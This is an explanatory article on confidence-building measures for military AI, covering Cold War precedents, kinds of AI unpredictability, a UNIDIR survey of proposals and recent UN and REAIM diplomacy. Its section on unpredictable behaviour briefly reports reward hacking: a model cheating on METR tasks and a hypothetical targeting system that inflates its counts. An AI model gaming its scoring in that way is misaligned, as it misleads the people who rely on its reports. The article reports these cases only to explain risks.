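# Confidence-building measures and the unpredictability of AI in international security

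## What confidence-building measures are, and what is unpredictable about AI

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are planned, usually voluntary steps that states take to reduce mistrust, misreading and the risk of unintended conflict. For example, a government might announce a large military exercise in advance, name an official the other side can call, or agree to keep its troops away from a border. Diplomats designed most of these measures for armies, warships and missiles. In recent years, governments and researchers have asked whether similar measures could reduce the dangers artificial intelligence (AI) poses to international security, especially the danger that comes from its unpredictability.

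The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as procedures that states plan in advance to keep fighting from breaking out or getting worse, to ease military tension and to help countries trust each other. According to UNODA, states do not need equal forces or a shared view of their situation, but the measures fail unless they share a wish to avoid escalation. UNODA also sees no correlation between the number of CBMs a state takes part in and how secure it is.

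Two states can end up in a war that neither wants. For example, one state moves three divisions towards a border for an autumn exercise. Its neighbour can see the divisions but not their orders, and an exercise looks much like the first days of an invasion. The neighbour calls up reserves as a precaution, and the first state, knowing that its own exercise is harmless, may suspect the neighbour's motives. A faulty radar or a pilot who strays over the border can start the same sequence. A United Nations report records that the General Assembly has encouraged CBMs as a way to prevent "the unintended and accidental outbreak of hostilities".

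An example with invented figures shows how advance notice helps. Suppose that one troop concentration in a hundred is preparation for an attack. If nobody gives notice, each concentration carries a 1% chance of attack. Now suppose that states announce 95% of their harmless exercises, while attackers falsely announce an exercise only half the time. An announced concentration then carries about a 0.5% chance of attack, and an unannounced one about 9%. Neighbours can worry less about announced exercises and watch the other concentrations closely. If attackers gave notice as often as everybody else, announcements would not help neighbours tell exercises from attacks. This is one reason why states also invite foreign observers, who are harder to deceive because they see the exercise in person.

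### From Helsinki to Vienna

Confidence-building measures are centuries old. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975, according to Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The United States and the Soviet Union already had a hotline (1963) and an agreement on incidents at sea (1972). On 1 August 1975, at the end of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), 35 states from both Cold War blocs and from neutral Europe adopted its *Final Act* in Helsinki. According to the OSCE, the conference's successor, many of them feared that the large exercises of the time could serve as cover for a surprise attack. They therefore made a political promise, without legal force, to notify one another of exercises involving 25,000 troops or more, normally 21 days ahead.

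In January 1976 the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament that Britain and its allies had given notice of seven NATO exercises since Helsinki, including every major one above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). This is evidence that one side complied in the first few months. It is much harder to show that giving notice made war less likely.

Two later agreements strengthened this promise. According to the National Defense University chronology of the Helsinki process, negotiators met in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986 and agreed on measures that included verification, so states could check a notice instead of having to trust it. The Vienna Document of 1990 covered both immediate risk reduction and routine contact between armed forces, with on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information.

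Some of these inherited measures may no longer work. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the Board, which advises the UN Secretary-General, found that crisis lines and launch notifications still lower the risk of miscalculation. It also found declining participation and uneven practice in several established measures. Measures that stood alone tended to lose participants, and those that belonged to treaties weakened when states abandoned the treaties. The Board concluded that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account, because contested narratives and disinformation now play such a large part in conflicts. In its discussions of nuclear risk, it distinguished trust, which often takes long political investment, from confidence, which can grow even where there is little trust because it needs only a procedure that both sides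 carry out.

### Types of measure

Puscas divides CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid. The actions to take include transparency measures, in which a state gives others information through a declaration, a notification or a visit. A standard example is announcing a rocket launch beforehand so that other states' early-warning crews know what they are detecting. Cooperation measures are activities that states carry out together. In 2016, OSCE members agreed to each nominate a contact point for incidents involving information technology, and UN members have since held tabletop exercises to practise using a similar worldwide directory of contacts.

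Constraint measures set out military actions that states should avoid or limit. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three calendar years. The repository in UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* also lists smaller constraints, such as covering the barrels of artillery and ships' guns. Puscas observes that states have promoted constraints less often than other CBMs in multilateral talks, and mostly in bilateral or regional ones. This is understandable, since a state that gives notice of an exercise can still hold it, while a constraint may prevent it from doing so.

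CBMs are voluntary, but abandoning them can have consequences. UNIDIR's specialists told Puscas that states which suddenly dropped a long-standing practice met stern political reactions, so a state that reports regularly comes to be expected to keep reporting. CBMs also don't have to restrict weapons. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the framing paper that opened the UNIDIR project, notes that they need not limit a country's development or adoption of AI at all. This is a large part of their appeal to states that would refuse a treaty.

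Experts on outer space divide the measures differently. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space* (2013), fifteen government experts, including ones from the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus that there are in general two types of measure, "those dealing with capabilities and those dealing with behaviours". Measures dealing with capabilities include publishing what a state spends on military space systems and showing foreign visitors round a launch site. Those dealing with behaviour include warning other states before moving a satellite close to theirs, or when a dead spacecraft will fall out of orbit and might hit something.

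The same experts set three criteria for a proposed measure. At least one actor should already have shown that it can be applied and that it works, other parties should be able to confirm that a state is carrying it out, and it should reduce the causes of mistrust or miscalculation about what states are doing and what they intend. These criteria are reasonable for launches and satellites, because a rocket is visible from far away. The second is hard to meet for military AI, because much of what matters about a system is software. A drone looks the same from outside before and after an update that lets it choose its own route.

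### What "unpredictable" can mean

In late May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups to discuss CBMs for AI and polled them on particular proposals. According to Puscas's summary, which names no country, participants suggested that CBMs could provide guardrails for a technology that is generally hard to predict at present, and could give the international community "some certainty" about it. They expected AI to affect conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction and strategic risks.

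This hope is plausible, but AI is "hard to predict" in at least three different ways. First, nobody knows exactly what AI systems can do today, or what they will be able to do and when. Second, a system that has passed its tests may still behave strangely in conditions the tests didn't cover. Third, states are uncertain about what AI their rivals have, how they use it and what they intend to do with it.

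The army divisions discussed at Helsinki raised only the last of these problems. Both sides had a fair idea of what an armoured division could do, and a division would not cross a frontier without orders just because conditions had changed. But each side doubted the other's intentions. CBMs were developed to reduce that doubt, so it is an open question how far they help with the other two problems, which a state can face even when it has no rival.

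### Unpredictable capability

Recent test results show how fast a judgement about AI can go out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, the foundation measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software through which a model sees the test and acts in it. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. An official who wrote in April that AI could not solve such puzzles would have been wrong by September, and would then have had to decide which of the two scores described the model.

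The second difficulty, knowing what a model can do now, is if anything more awkward for diplomacy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours on the same set of tasks, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting a cheated task as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how good the model is, but the more than twentyfold range shows how uncertain such measurements are. A foreign government relying on a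 press release will not produce a better estimate than a specialist group with direct access to the model.

Forecasts have not removed the uncertainty about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at about its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Defence planners can prepare for any one of these paths, but preparing for all of them is expensive, and planners are tempted to assume that a rival is on the fastest.

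There is also serious evidence that AI progress is predictable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of roughly 16 points a year. By this measure, the frontier advanced in 2026 at close to the rate anyone could have projected from the index a year earlier, with no great leap.

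Both sets of figures can be right, because test scores don't rise in proportion to ability. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^−(c−d)), where c is the model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. If c starts five units below d and rises by one unit, the score goes from 0.7% to 1.8%, and hardly anyone notices. If the same rise takes c from half a unit below d to half a unit above it, the score goes from 38% to 62%. So when ability grows steadily, the score on each test barely changes for a long time, then jumps as ability nears that test's difficulty.

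The regular growth of Epoch's index should temper some of the claims that AI is wholly unforeseeable. But a cautious analyst might not rely on it too heavily, for two reasons. First, Epoch also found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the trend has already changed once. Second, governments mostly worry about particular skills, such as finding a flaw in another country's networks, rather than average ability. Steady growth in the average does not show when one of those skills will become good enough to use.

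### Unpredictable behaviour

A state may know exactly what system it has bought without knowing what it will do. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, the risk survey that preceded UNIDIR's consultation, describes the main technical causes.

Brittleness is the most familiar kind of unpredictability in AI. A brittle system works well inside the range of conditions it was trained for and fails abruptly outside it. Even a carefully designed vision system trained on thousands of pictures of ships may fail to recognise one in unusual weather. Brittleness is dangerous because good performance within the range does not show where the range ends. Puscas notes that robots and self-driving vehicles have looked deceptively capable for this reason. Brittle systems are poorly suited to war, since an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the designers did not think of.

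Puscas's military example is a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that patrols near a contested border at a time of high tension, over mountains, lakes and villages. Its vision-based navigation software, trained on simulated flights and aerial footage, backs up satellite positioning in case someone jams the signal. At the border the vision system fails, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace. No one ordered the crossing, and neither government expected it. The neighbour sees a military aircraft cross the border during a crisis, can easily read this as a provocation or an attack, and may shoot. The harm in this scenario comes from a software failure followed by the other side's misinterpretation of it.

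In the 2023 survey, Puscas noted that some newer systems, including large language models, generalise better than older ones. But she cautioned that a system that copes with more situations also creates new safety problems and needs wider testing.

A misspecified goal is a different kind of fault. Designers have to turn what they want into something a machine can score, and the score never quite matches what they want. In a well-known case, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collected learned to dump dust in a corner and collect it again. Engineers call this reward hacking, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is at least closely related. Puscas applies the idea to a target-recognition system rewarded for each military truck it detects. The system might circle over a small area and report the same truck again and again. Officers would then receive an inflated count of enemy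 vehicles and have no reason to doubt it. Designers catch many such faults in training, but she thinks it is impractical to assume they will catch them all.

Interaction between AI systems is another source of unpredictability. Two systems can each behave as their makers intended and still produce a result that neither maker wanted, because the output of one is the input of the other. For example, air-defence software on both sides of a border might be programmed to keep its alert level 10% above the level it observes on the other side. Together, the two programs would double the alert level in about seven exchanges and keep raising it. Neither state could find this fault by testing its own program alone, because the fault also depends on the other side's program. People can get into the same spiral, but more slowly, and somebody usually has time to ask what is going on. Puscas points out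 that an algorithm may finish in seconds a task that used to take hours, which leaves less time for de-escalation.

Puscas's framing paper stresses that these failures differ greatly in their possible consequences. Software that sends supplies to the wrong unit embarrasses its owner. An air-defence system that prompts its crew to fire at something harmless may start a crisis, and an error in nuclear operations would be orders of magnitude worse. For CBMs, the failures that matter most are those another state can see and misread.

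### Uncertainty about rivals, and which measure fits which problem

Even if AI systems were perfectly reliable and their progress were predictable, states would still be uncertain about one another. Satellites can count tanks in a depot, but they cannot show whether the crews receive their targets from a decision-support system (software that informs or recommends military decisions) or how closely a commander checks its recommendations. Cyber capabilities are similarly hard to observe, and Puscas reports that UNIDIR's experts therefore regard self-reporting as the cornerstone of diplomacy in that field. But a government may report wrong information because two of its agencies failed to coordinate, and others who compare the report with public sources may take the mistake for a lie.

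A measure that helps with one of these problems can be useless against another. If the state that owned the drone at the border had announced its patrols and explained that software would fly them, the neighbour would have known more about its rival's practice and might have given some weight to the possibility of a malfunction. The announcement would not have kept the drone on its own side. Common testing standards, which the Advisory Board includes among the possible measures for AI, might have revealed the weakness before the flight, but they would not reassure a neighbour that did not know whether the owner applied them. Meetings where experts discuss the direction of the technology would help both states prepare for next year's capabilities, but would be of little use in the ten minutes after the drone crossed the border.

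A telephone link between the two commands would help in those ten minutes, but the officer who calls to say that the drone has malfunctioned may not know why, or whether the next one will do the same. However sincere he is, he may then be unable to reassure his counterpart. Callers on Cold War hotlines faced this problem less often. A state that discloses its intentions still cannot say how a system it does not fully understand will behave, and admitting this frankly may alarm a neighbour more than silence would.

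These problems also make each other worse. Because capabilities change quickly, last year's declaration is a poor guide to what a rival has now. That uncertainty encourages states to field systems before testing them properly, which makes the systems' behaviour less predictable. According to the Advisory Board, states have yet to settle whether CBMs for military AI should address safety, security or both, which actors they should cover, and what outcomes they are meant to prevent. The Board expects such measures to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term.

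Constraints have one clear advantage, which is that a state that keeps AI out of a particular function does not have to predict how AI would perform in it, however capable future models are or however oddly they behave. But a neighbouring state has to believe that the software is really absent, and it cannot check this by watching from a distance, as it can with the cover on a gun barrel.

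## The UNIDIR consultation on which measures states would accept

The delegates who described CBMs as guardrails were taking part in the last stage of a UNIDIR project that began in 2022. In the framing paper, Puscas planned to work towards a roadmap for CBMs on AI in two phases. UNIDIR would first map the risks, then consult governments and others on possible measures. States had been calling for such measures for some time, but hardly anyone had said what they would contain. The Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons scheduled CBMs for discussion in 2023 and 2024, but Puscas found that multilateral bodies had not discussed at length what CBMs for AI might look like or who would take part.

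### A map of the risks

In the 2023 risk survey, Puscas divides the dangers into risks of the technology and risks to global security. The first group includes safety risks, which are unintended failures such as a stray drone or a truck counted twice. It also includes deliberate attacks on AI systems and problems that arise when people work with them.

Attackers may want to steal a system's secrets, corrupt its output or disable it. One kind of theft is model extraction, in which the attacker records how a system responds to a large number of inputs and uses the responses to build a close copy. Studying a model's inner workings can also help an attacker manipulate it later. Puscas notes that extraction works best when the attacker already has some information about the model. A state that publishes technical details as a CBM, to reassure its neighbours, may therefore also help someone copy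 or fool its systems. This gives governments a legitimate reason to keep such details secret, but a rival can't easily tell whether a government is protecting its systems or has something to hide.

The risks of human–machine interaction include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Puscas, operators are particularly likely to react wrongly or too late when a system fails after working well for a long time. A good record can therefore make a rare failure more dangerous. This is a problem for relying on testing alone to deal with unpredictable behaviour, since passing more tests also gives operators more reason to trust the system.

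The global security cluster has three parts:

- **Miscalculation** covers errors that enter a government's judgement, for example when intelligence officers use a language model to summarise reports or a forecasting tool to predict unrest.
- **Escalation** covers the ways AI could intensify a conflict, whether through a weapon or through software that advises a commander.
- **Proliferation** includes both the use of AI to develop other weapons and the spread of AI software that many different groups can adapt.

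One incident can involve several of these risks. For example, a vision system might mistake a supply convoy for a missile unit, an analyst might trust the result, and the government might conclude that its neighbour is preparing to attack. Better testing might prevent the first mistake, better training the second, and a call to the neighbour the third, even after the first two had been made. Puscas did not rank the risks because she wanted states to decide which ones to tackle. As a result, the proposals that delegates considered in 2024 addressed very different dangers.

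### The guardrail argument

UNIDIR held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it. Puscas's summary describes the guardrails as a response to "the general lack of predictability around the technology, at least in the present context".

The last six words could mean either that AI will become easier to predict as the technology matures or that states need CBMs for now because they have no regulations to rely on. Other remarks at the workshop fit the second reading better. Delegates valued the flexibility of CBMs because it would let them begin a dialogue before anyone had regulated the technology, and some expected that certain CBMs might eventually become binding rules. But the summary doesn't settle which reading is right or indicate how long the present context will last.

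The word "guardrail" also makes the argument more modest than it may sound. A guardrail limits the damage when a car leaves the road, but it does not make the driver more predictable. A hotline or a ban on using AI in some weapon could limit damage in a similar way, though it is harder to see how a published national strategy would.

Delegates suggested that states might cooperate on incident reporting or on "some form of mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour". This suggestion addresses unpredictable behaviour more directly than any other in the summary. It would have helped in the case of the stray drone, provided the owner noticed the fault before the neighbour fired. UNIDIR did not put it to the vote as a separate measure.

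Some participants worried that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. This reply is convincing for measures such as a hotline, which two governments can use without defining AI. It is less convincing for a promise not to use AI for a particular purpose, since a state could say that its software doesn't count as AI.

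The delegates also disagreed about whether to start with regional or global talks. Those who favoured regional talks pointed out that CBMs for cyber security had worked well at that level. Those who favoured global talks feared that small groups would develop separate ideas of risk and safety that nobody could later reconcile. They also warned that malicious actors could move to countries without constraints. The regional case looks stronger for a drone near a border, because only a few states need to be able to reach each other, but the global case is stronger for software that anyone can download.

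### Ten proposals and their scores

Puscas put ten measures to the delegates, some with two options for carrying them out. Delegates scored every option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability and for impact. Acceptability meant whether the measure was politically acceptable and feasible, and impact meant the positive effect they expected from it.

| Proposed measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
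|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National AI strategies | Commit publicly to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share good practice in writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2. Common definitions and standards for AI safety | Exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | A new international mechanism, such as an intergovernmental forum | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 3. Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish general information on review methods | 3.0 | 3.3 |
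| | Fund or sponsor training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4. Military-to-military dialogue | Regular exchanges on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Exchanges on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 5. Civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity | Support research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 6. Measures for specific applications | Identify the highest risks and agree on principles, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
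| 7. Autonomous weapons | A code of conduct with red lines | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 8. Testing and evaluation of AI | Publish good practice voluntarily | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 9. Non-proliferation and misuse | Strengthen controls at home | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | Bring experts together internationally | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10. A UN expert group on CBMs for AI | Establish one, for example under the General Assembly | 2.5 | 2.7 |

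Delegates most readily accepted a promise to write a national AI strategy, the measure that would commit their governments least. A state chooses the contents of its strategy itself and needs nobody's agreement. Puscas thinks the measure's score of 3.7 may partly reflect how little it demands politically, and partly the fact that many states still had no strategy. Yet she observes elsewhere in the study that national strategies do not in themselves build trust between adversaries, open channels of communication or clarify how states would handle an incident. The measure is therefore of little help with the problems that CBMs are supposed to solve.

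Legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful, follow the same pattern. Delegates found funding other countries' training more acceptable (3.3) than publishing how their own governments carry out reviews (3.0). Cost seems to matter as well as secrecy. Bringing experts together to discuss misuse scored 3.5, while strengthening domestic controls scored 3.3. Puscas suggests that states may have thought their domestic controls were already adequate, or that international exchanges would help improve them. A simpler explanation is that a conference costs less than a new enforcement agency.

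Measures for specific applications scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. They included joint declarations in which states might agree not to use AI in certain high-risk areas. Delegates apparently thought such promises would have more impact than the other options, but were less sure that their governments would make them.

Military-to-military exchanges come closest to an exception. Armed forces would meet regularly, perhaps once a year, to discuss situations in which autonomous systems might cause a conflict to escalate. Delegates considered this option both useful and possible, scoring it 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. Officers would have to reveal something about their doctrine and rules of engagement, which is more than a published strategy usually requires. But they would not have to sign anything, which Puscas thinks helps to explain the scores.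 The exchanges would mainly reduce uncertainty about rivals. They might also help with unpredictable behaviour if officers discussed in advance how they would recognise a malfunction.

The UN expert group received the lowest scores for both acceptability and impact. Puscas warns against reading this as a rejection of the subject, because some states feared duplicating existing work and small delegations can't attend every meeting. One participant spoke of avoiding "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some respondents gave new international mechanisms high scores.

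Acceptability was generally a poor guide to impact. Across all sixteen options, the correlation between the two average scores was about 0.47, but it falls to about 0.1 without the expert group. Diplomats who choose the measures that meet the least resistance shouldn't expect to get the ones they think most useful.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Puscas presents the results as illustrative and says that a larger group might have answered differently. UNIDIR selected the participating states. Every UN regional group was represented, but governments willing to attend a workshop on CBMs probably favour them more than other governments do. The published scores do not identify countries, so readers cannot tell whether the states with the most advanced military AI agreed with the rest. A code of conduct that scored 3.0 would be a very different proposal if the United States, Russia and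 China opposed it.

Puscas does not give the number of respondents, so small differences are hard to interpret. With twenty respondents, for example, an average would rise by 0.1 if two of them each raised their score by one point. The gap between 3.7 and 2.5 is probably real, but the order of the options scoring between 3.2 and 3.5 means very little. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a measure scores 3.0 if everybody gives it a 3 or if half give it a 4 and half a 2. Puscas connects the code of conduct's middling score with polarised views in the Geneva talks, so that score could realistically reflect a split.

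A more basic limitation is that the impact scores record only what delegates expected, since no state had tried most of these proposals for AI. Similar measures in other fields have had mixed results. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have submitted its annual declarations inconsistently. The survey is decent evidence of what a group of diplomats thought feasible in May 2024, but very weak evidence about what would prevent a war.

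### Whether CBMs can replace a treaty

Much of the disagreement at Geneva is about what CBMs are for. Since about 2014, many states have wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some of them fear that voluntary measures will take its place. In a 2023 proposal that Puscas cites, Pakistan argued that CBMs have meaning alongside binding rules, which they complement but do not replace. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted in 2022 that CBMs must not substitute for a legally binding instrument. Ten states that proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, did the same.

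They reason that when a state reports on its weapons under a treaty, others can compare the report with what the treaty requires. Without a treaty, a state can truthfully report that it has fielded a weapon its neighbours consider unacceptable, and it will have broken no promise. A government that doesn't want binding rules can also point to its voluntary measures as proof that it is already doing something.

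In March 2023, the United Kingdom's delegation said that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". It added that CBMs would not prevent states from agreeing on a treaty later, and that states would still need CBMs to put a treaty into practice. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and give priority to CBMs to create better conditions for progress. In a 2022 working paper, Russia referred to the role of CBMs in regional and global collective security, without tying them to a treaty.

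Pakistan and the United Kingdom can both be right, because treaties and CBMs address different problems. A treaty might prohibit a weapon that its operators can't control, while a telephone line could let a government explain to its neighbour why a lawful drone had just crossed the border. The main question is whether work on CBMs makes a treaty less likely, either by taking up diplomats' limited time or by removing the pressure on reluctant governments. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda took the more hopeful view that voluntary measures can be a baseline for binding ones.

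Puscas observes that each government's view of CBMs has matched its general position in the talks, which makes these arguments hard to weigh on their merits. This may have affected the survey too. She suggests that some states may have held back from supporting a code of conduct on autonomous weapons, even if they saw its benefits, because promoting it could weaken their case for a treaty. If so, the code's score of 3.0 partly reflects negotiating tactics.

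A year after the workshop, *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) described the global talks on military AI as deadlocked and treated CBMs as a promising way forward. Romansky attributed part of the deadlock to a perception that states must trade off security against ethics and law. Voluntary measures may avoid that trade-off, but only if the governments with the most advanced systems are willing to take part.

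### Who has signed the voluntary texts

The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it make non-binding commitments on testing, legal review, personnel training and other matters. Several of these commitments resemble UNIDIR's later proposals, and a public commitment to test weapons properly is itself a modest CBM.

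That same month, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series it began with South Korea. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), more than 50 countries endorsed the outcome of the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed that of the 2024 summit in Seoul. The United States supported both texts, while China supported only the one from The Hague. However, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, states that China supported neither.

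The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and neither power endorsed its outcome. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still fewer than after either earlier summit. The list includes France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

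Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS specifically mentions the dispute over Greenland. A government's decision not to sign a text is therefore weak evidence that it objects to the measures in it.

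The outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), includes a paragraph on CBMs. It invites states to share information on their policies, oversight and legal reviews, and encourages joint seminars and tabletop exercises. It mentions only "exploring opportunities" for visits to facilities and "considering" arrangements for crisis communication. The language becomes more cautious as the measures become more demanding, much as acceptability fell in the UNIDIR survey. The paragraph also describes CBMs as a possible complement to existing multilateral mechanisms, wording that both Pakistan and the United Kingdom could accept.

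All three kinds of unpredictability appear in the document. Its endorsers recognise that rapid advances in capability may outpace the methods for assuring that systems work, and they ask states to consider unanticipated, emergent behaviour in their risk assessments. But the CBMs themselves have the narrower purpose of reducing misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation between states. Incident reporting appears only among the recommendations for action at the national level, so a government could follow that recommendation and record every malfunction without telling other states about any of them.

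RSIS compares the document with the work of an expert commission that had advised the summits. States adopted two of the commission's five core recommendations. They left out a permanent mechanism for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The omission of the permanent mechanism was predictable from the UNIDIR survey, in which delegates had been unenthusiastic about new institutions.

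### Resolutions at the General Assembly

Discussion of military AI took place mostly in groups outside the United Nations until 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, resolution 79/239, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In it, member states noted the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. They encouraged further exchanges and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resolution does not mention CBMs by name, but some of what it encourages, such as sharing good practice, would count as CBMs.

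The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), appeared in June and summarised what states saw as the opportunities and dangers. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, then approved a second resolution on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

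The American vote was a change of direction. The United States had launched its own declaration in 2023 and endorsed both of the first two REAIM texts, but between November 2025 and February 2026 it opposed the UN resolution and did not join the A Coruña document. It may still have wanted some kinds of CBM, since a government can dislike large multilateral texts and still want a direct line to a rival.

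The Assembly's resolution passed overwhelmingly, but it provided only for a single three-day meeting, which UNODA scheduled for 15 to 17 June 2026 in Geneva. The meeting would be informal and open to companies and researchers as well as governments, and UNODA would afterwards send the First Committee a factual summary. This is a much more modest step than the expert group that scored 2.5 in the UNIDIR survey. The 167 votes are not directly comparable with the 45 endorsements at A Coruña, partly because voting for a meeting commits a government to less than promising to share information about its armed forces, and partly because fewer than half of UN members went to A Coruña.

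Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, conclude that global efforts on AI and security grew in both breadth and depth during 2025. The number of meetings and resolutions clearly shows the growth in breadth. Growth in depth is more doubtful for CBMs, because these decisions led to talks about possible measures but no agreed multilateral procedure that an officer could use during a crisis.

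### The autonomous-weapons talks

States negotiate on autonomous weapons in a separate, older set of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Some unpredictability is therefore part of the design, even when the weapon works as intended.

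Support for rules on lethal autonomous weapons has been broad. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on them by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. States supporting the text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, expressed concern about the weapons' consequences for international peace and security, including miscalculation and escalation. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

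The convention's parties met in Geneva the following month for their Seventh Review Conference. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the convention works by consensus, a single objection could block it. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings that week had to be cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

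The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

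These events offer some evidence on whether CBMs draw support away from a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama proposed treaty negotiations and also endorsed the CBMs in the A Coruña document, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. None of the three states named as opponents of the treaty plan endorsed the document, so in this case they did not offer voluntary measures in place of binding rules, which is what treaty supporters feared reluctant governments would do. One summit text and one conference can't settle the matter, and a government might still use the two-year mandate to argue for a voluntary code in 2028.

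The ICRC wants the eventual treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. To draft such a ban, the expert group would have to decide how much unpredictability is too much and how to measure it. States would then need to compare how they test their systems, and publishing good practice in testing was among the measures most acceptable to delegates in UNIDIR's consultation.

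## Incidents at sea, notified exercises and uncrewed military craft

A treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away, and navies already share the sea with uncrewed craft. UNIDIR identified 60 programmes for uncrewed boats and submarines in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024. It also counted more than 40 attacks involving such craft, with a notable rise since 2023. Even an unarmed boat can ram a ship, or come so close that a nervous crew opens fire. Proposals for managing these encounters usually start with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

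### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

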